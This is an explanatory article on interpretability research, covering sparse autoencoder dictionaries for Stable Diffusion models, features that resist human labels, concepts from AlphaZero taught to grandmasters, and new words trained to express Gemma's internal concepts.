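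An image model represented one snake as a combination of "twisted" and "gecko". A picture of a crane took its shape from "stork" and its appearance from the lifting machine. In another picture, "sweet peppers" contributed to fingers, apparently because peppers and fingers have similar shapes. People would not guess these connections from the words, but can easily describe them after seeing them. So a model can represent something in an unfamiliar way that people can still put into words.

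The mixtures also worked better than ordinary prompts found by an automatic search. Across 188 concepts, pictures made from the mixtures had an FID of 9.8, compared with 18.2 for the prompts. But a mixture that can replace the word "snake" isn't necessarily what the network uses when it processes that word.

This method always gives an answer in words, so it can't discover a feature that no words describe. Zeng, Chen and Wong's method in *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) has a similar limitation. They recorded activations in the middle of a U-Net for 24,700 captions of food photographs and grouped similar activations. They then used the captions in each group to identify what its members had in common, such as square dishes or purple vegetables.

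Chefer and colleagues' method could still help answer Wolfram's question about which prompts come closest to a strange picture. Someone could use one of his random embeddings to generate 100 pictures, each from different starting noise, and then search for a mixture of words that reproduces them. If the pictures had nothing in common, there would be no concept to describe.

### How sparse autoencoders work

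Individual units are often hard to interpret because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular combination of units. Features interfere with one another if too many are active at once, so this works best when only a few are.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. It takes a list of activations, h, and rewrites it as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary:

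h ≈ h′ = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction that stays the same for all pictures. Each s is the strength of that feature at one place in one picture, and most of the strengths are zero. Training minimises

loss = |h − h′|² + λ × (number of strengths that are not zero).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose that h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 with two features and 0.1 with one, so training favours using the third feature alone.

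The number of nonzero strengths is hard to minimise directly, so researchers often keep only the k largest strengths and set the others to zero. The main loss is then the reconstruction error. They usually add a small term to the loss to train features that have stopped responding to anything.

### Two dictionaries of image features

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one to four steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which took 50 steps in the experiments.

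| | Surkov and colleagues | Tinaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 4 of the 11 blocks that receive the prompt | 3 blocks in or near the middle of the U-Net |
| Stage of generation | A single step | Start, middle and end |
| Training prompts | 1.5 million | 200,000 |
| Size of each dictionary | 5,120 features | 5,120 features |
| Source of labels | GPT-4o, for one block | Overlap with objects in the picture |

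The researchers chose 5,120 features, four times the 1,280 activations at each position. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations more accurately, and Surkov and colleagues used 12,288 features for a layer of the newer generator Flux-schnell. Several features can also have the same label, such as "tree". The size of a dictionary therefore doesn't measure how many concepts a model has, with or without names.

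Others have since used the method. *TIDE* (2025) presents autoencoders for diffusion transformers, and *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) is about larger generators.

### How many features resist a label?

Surkov and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4o pictures that activated a feature to different degrees, along with some that didn't activate it, and asked it for a caption of at most 15 words. For the block that mainly controls composition, the captions included "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" and the vaguer "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The captions were informative on average. The matching feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of the pictures generated from the 100 prompts most similar to each caption, compared with 6 per cent for the random baseline.

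This procedure can't measure the share of features without a name, because the instructions call for a phrase and don't mention the possibility that the pictures have nothing in common. The captions for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory, so 15,360 of the 20,480 features have no systematic label. But the researchers could describe many of these features themselves, including ones for animals' lower jaws and the buttons on a suit. They examined the nine features in the middle block that were most active for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue, and found one hard to interpret. Nine features from one prompt are too few to estimate the share.

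Tinaz and colleagues used software to outline the objects in 40,000 generated pictures. They gave a feature an object's name if its active area matched the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. They don't report how many features met this standard. Some features that are easy to describe would fail it. For example, a feature that responded exactly to the left half of every dog would have an IoU of only 0.5 with "dog". Surkov and colleagues found a similar feature for the left side of animals' faces.

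### Reading the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues also used the labels to predict where objects would appear. At the first of the 50 steps, when the denoiser's estimate of the clean image still shows nothing recognisable, they looked up the labels of the features active at each position. They then marked the positions whose labels were closest in meaning to a noun in the prompt.

For 5,000 new prompts, the predicted areas matched the objects in the finished pictures with an average intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26. Two areas of equal size with that score share about 41 per cent of their area, so the prediction is rough but useful. The predictions barely improved after the middle of generation. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the prompt mattered most near the start of generation in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

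Tinaz and colleagues tested whether these features control the layout by trying to move ten kinds of object, such as dogs and apples, into a chosen quarter of the picture. They strengthened each object's features in that quarter and weakened them elsewhere. In a separate test, they strengthened features for cartoons, for paintings, and for sea and sand across the whole picture.

| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the chosen style or scene |
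|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| End | 23% | 78% |

An object would land in the right quarter 25 per cent of the time by chance. The second test is less demanding, because any increase in the picture's CLIP similarity to the target counted as a success. The comparison between stages isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used a setting ten times stronger at the start than in the middle to move objects. But the weaker changes in the middle already distorted the pictures without moving the objects, so a stronger setting probably wouldn't have helped.

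### Forcing one feature on

Surkov and colleagues also activated single features with an empty prompt and all the other features in the block switched off. In the composition block, this often produced the kind of object the caption described. In a block that controls colour and surface, it produced textures, which CLIP measured as slightly closer to the word "texture" than it did photographs of real textures.

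Activating single features alone in a third block, which adds local details, produced abstract pictures that the researchers could not relate to anything. Yet this block has features for suit buttons and animals' jaws, and for six of the nine features the researchers examined, strengthening or weakening the feature in ordinary pictures changed the expected detail. A feature with an ordinary meaning can therefore produce an unnameable picture when it is active alone. Later blocks normally receive many active features together, so a single one is unlike the inputs they were trained on.

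Surkov and colleagues also transferred features from one picture to another, for example to give a rabbit some of a pig's visual features. For eight of nine kinds of edit, this worked better than transferring individual units or the unprocessed activations. The features also worked in the full Stable Diffusion XL, but SDXL Turbo is derived from that model, so this isn't evidence that separately trained networks learn the same features.

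### Why a feature may have no label

Some unlabelled features are probably human concepts that the labelling method missed. Object outlines work poorly for recognising features that represent soft light, camera angle or painting style. A person who knew about lighting or textiles might name a feature that GPT-4o could not.

Others may combine two unrelated things, such as curtains and waterfalls, because the dictionary is too small to separate everything the network represents. People looking for what the pictures have in common would find nothing convincing. Retraining the autoencoder with a larger dictionary should split such a feature but leave a real unnamed concept intact.

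A feature can also be an artefact of the autoencoder. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge of the picture, whatever it showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these features to reduce the remaining error at positions where it can't find enough meaningful ones. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a version that keeps the largest feature strengths across a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between positions. If Tinaz and colleagues are right, this version should produce fewer of the corner and edge features.

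Some position features may be real, though. Surkov and colleagues could identify a position in the picture from SDXL Turbo's activations at that position with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about position, and an accurate dictionary might well include features for it.

An unnamed concept could also be missing from the dictionary, so giving every feature in it a good label wouldn't rule out unnamed ones elsewhere in the network. When the model was given a prompt, Tinaz and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for only 37 to 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, depending on the block, the stage and the number of features allowed. The rest could contain noise, rare features, or features that don't correspond to a single direction.

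### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The best evidence that a network has a concept people lack would be that people could learn it from the network and then do something they couldn't do before. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that contains no irrelevant information and that someone who learns it can use to solve a task.

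AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to require sophisticated ideas. For each position, they compared the network's activations along the continuation it chose with those along continuations it rejected. They searched for a direction, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, that consistently separated the two sets of activations.

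The researchers filtered the resulting concepts in two stages. In the first, they tested whether another network could learn them. This network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions for a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. In the examples they show, it learned the concept faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

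The second stage tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of every 10,000 original candidates passed both stages.

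Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper does not link the scores to names.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
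|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

The first three grandmasters each saw 12 puzzles at each stage, and the fourth saw 16. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop. The advance leaves a small weakness that makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster missed this plan but called it "clever" after seeing it. They solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of four new ones later. Another concept, about valuing space over material, was less successful. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the solutions, but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards.

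The scores suggest that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's internal representations, but not that they learned these particular concepts. The student network studied random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, but no group of grandmasters did. The players may have picked up AlphaZero's general style, or the later puzzles may have been easier. The novelty filter also measures how AlphaZero represents human games, not what grandmasters know.

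The grandmasters could explain the new ideas in ordinary chess language once they had seen them. Provoking a pawn advance, for example, is an old idea. Schut and colleagues think much of the novelty lies in when AlphaZero uses familiar ideas and how it combines them. A concept can therefore be new to people even if they have words for all its parts, which makes it harder to find unnamed concepts by looking for pictures that nobody can describe.

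### Coining words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent new words for what models represent. Calling a feature "sentiment", for example, encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them that the feature may differ.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may exist for any concept. They argue that a short new word is still useful because it is easier to use and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat".

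They tested the proposal on Gemma, a language model from Google, by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only that word's embedding. One such word made Gemma's answers more varied. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, but the new word made it much more likely to guess correctly within a given number of tries.

Those experiments taught human ideas to the model. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word to stand for Gemma's own idea of a good answer, using pairs of answers that Gemma had rated high and low. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers when the prompt used the new word to ask for "extremely" good ones, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. Gemma refused when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense. Refusals were often the answers it rated lowest.

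The new word therefore revealed something about how Gemma rates answers, but English can already express it, so the experiment did not teach anyone a new concept. Hewitt and colleagues note that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

Text-to-image models can also learn new words through methods that turn a set of pictures into a new token, but Chefer and colleagues describe the results as rigid and mostly outside the model's normal range. A word for an unnamed visual concept should work in combinations such as "a red one" or "two on a table", not just reproduce the same picture.

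### A similar test for images

Surkov's and Tinaz's teams labelled features but did not try to teach people the ones that lacked labels. An experiment like the one with AlphaZero could start with features that recur in separately trained generators and that people can't describe even after seeing many examples. One group would study pictures that activate such a feature, while a control group would study an equally varied set of pictures chosen at random. Both groups would then predict which new pictures activate the feature.

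Learning to recognise a feature would not be enough, because people could also learn to recognise one that responds only to the top left corner. The concept should also help them do something else. A generated picture has no measure of success comparable to the chance of winning in chess, but people could predict how strengthening the feature would change a picture they had not seen. With medical scans, they could try to predict a diagnosis that doctors confirmed later.

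A feature that nobody could learn might still be meaningful but too difficult for people. Researchers could then try to teach it to another network, as Schut and colleagues did before involving the grandmasters. If other networks couldn't learn it either, it would more likely be a quirk of the original network, like the metamers that other networks failed to recognise.

Existing dictionaries could help explain the pictures Wolfram made from random embeddings. Researchers could generate the pictures again in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and record which features were active. If an unidentifiable object activated known features for cloth, handles and shadows, it would probably be a mixture of familiar parts. If the autoencoder reconstructed the activations much less accurately than usual, the embedding had probably put the network in a state that ordinary prompts don't produce. The most interesting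 result would be an unlabelled feature that was strongly active in the strange picture and regularly active in ordinary ones, because researchers could then study what it does in the ordinary pictures.
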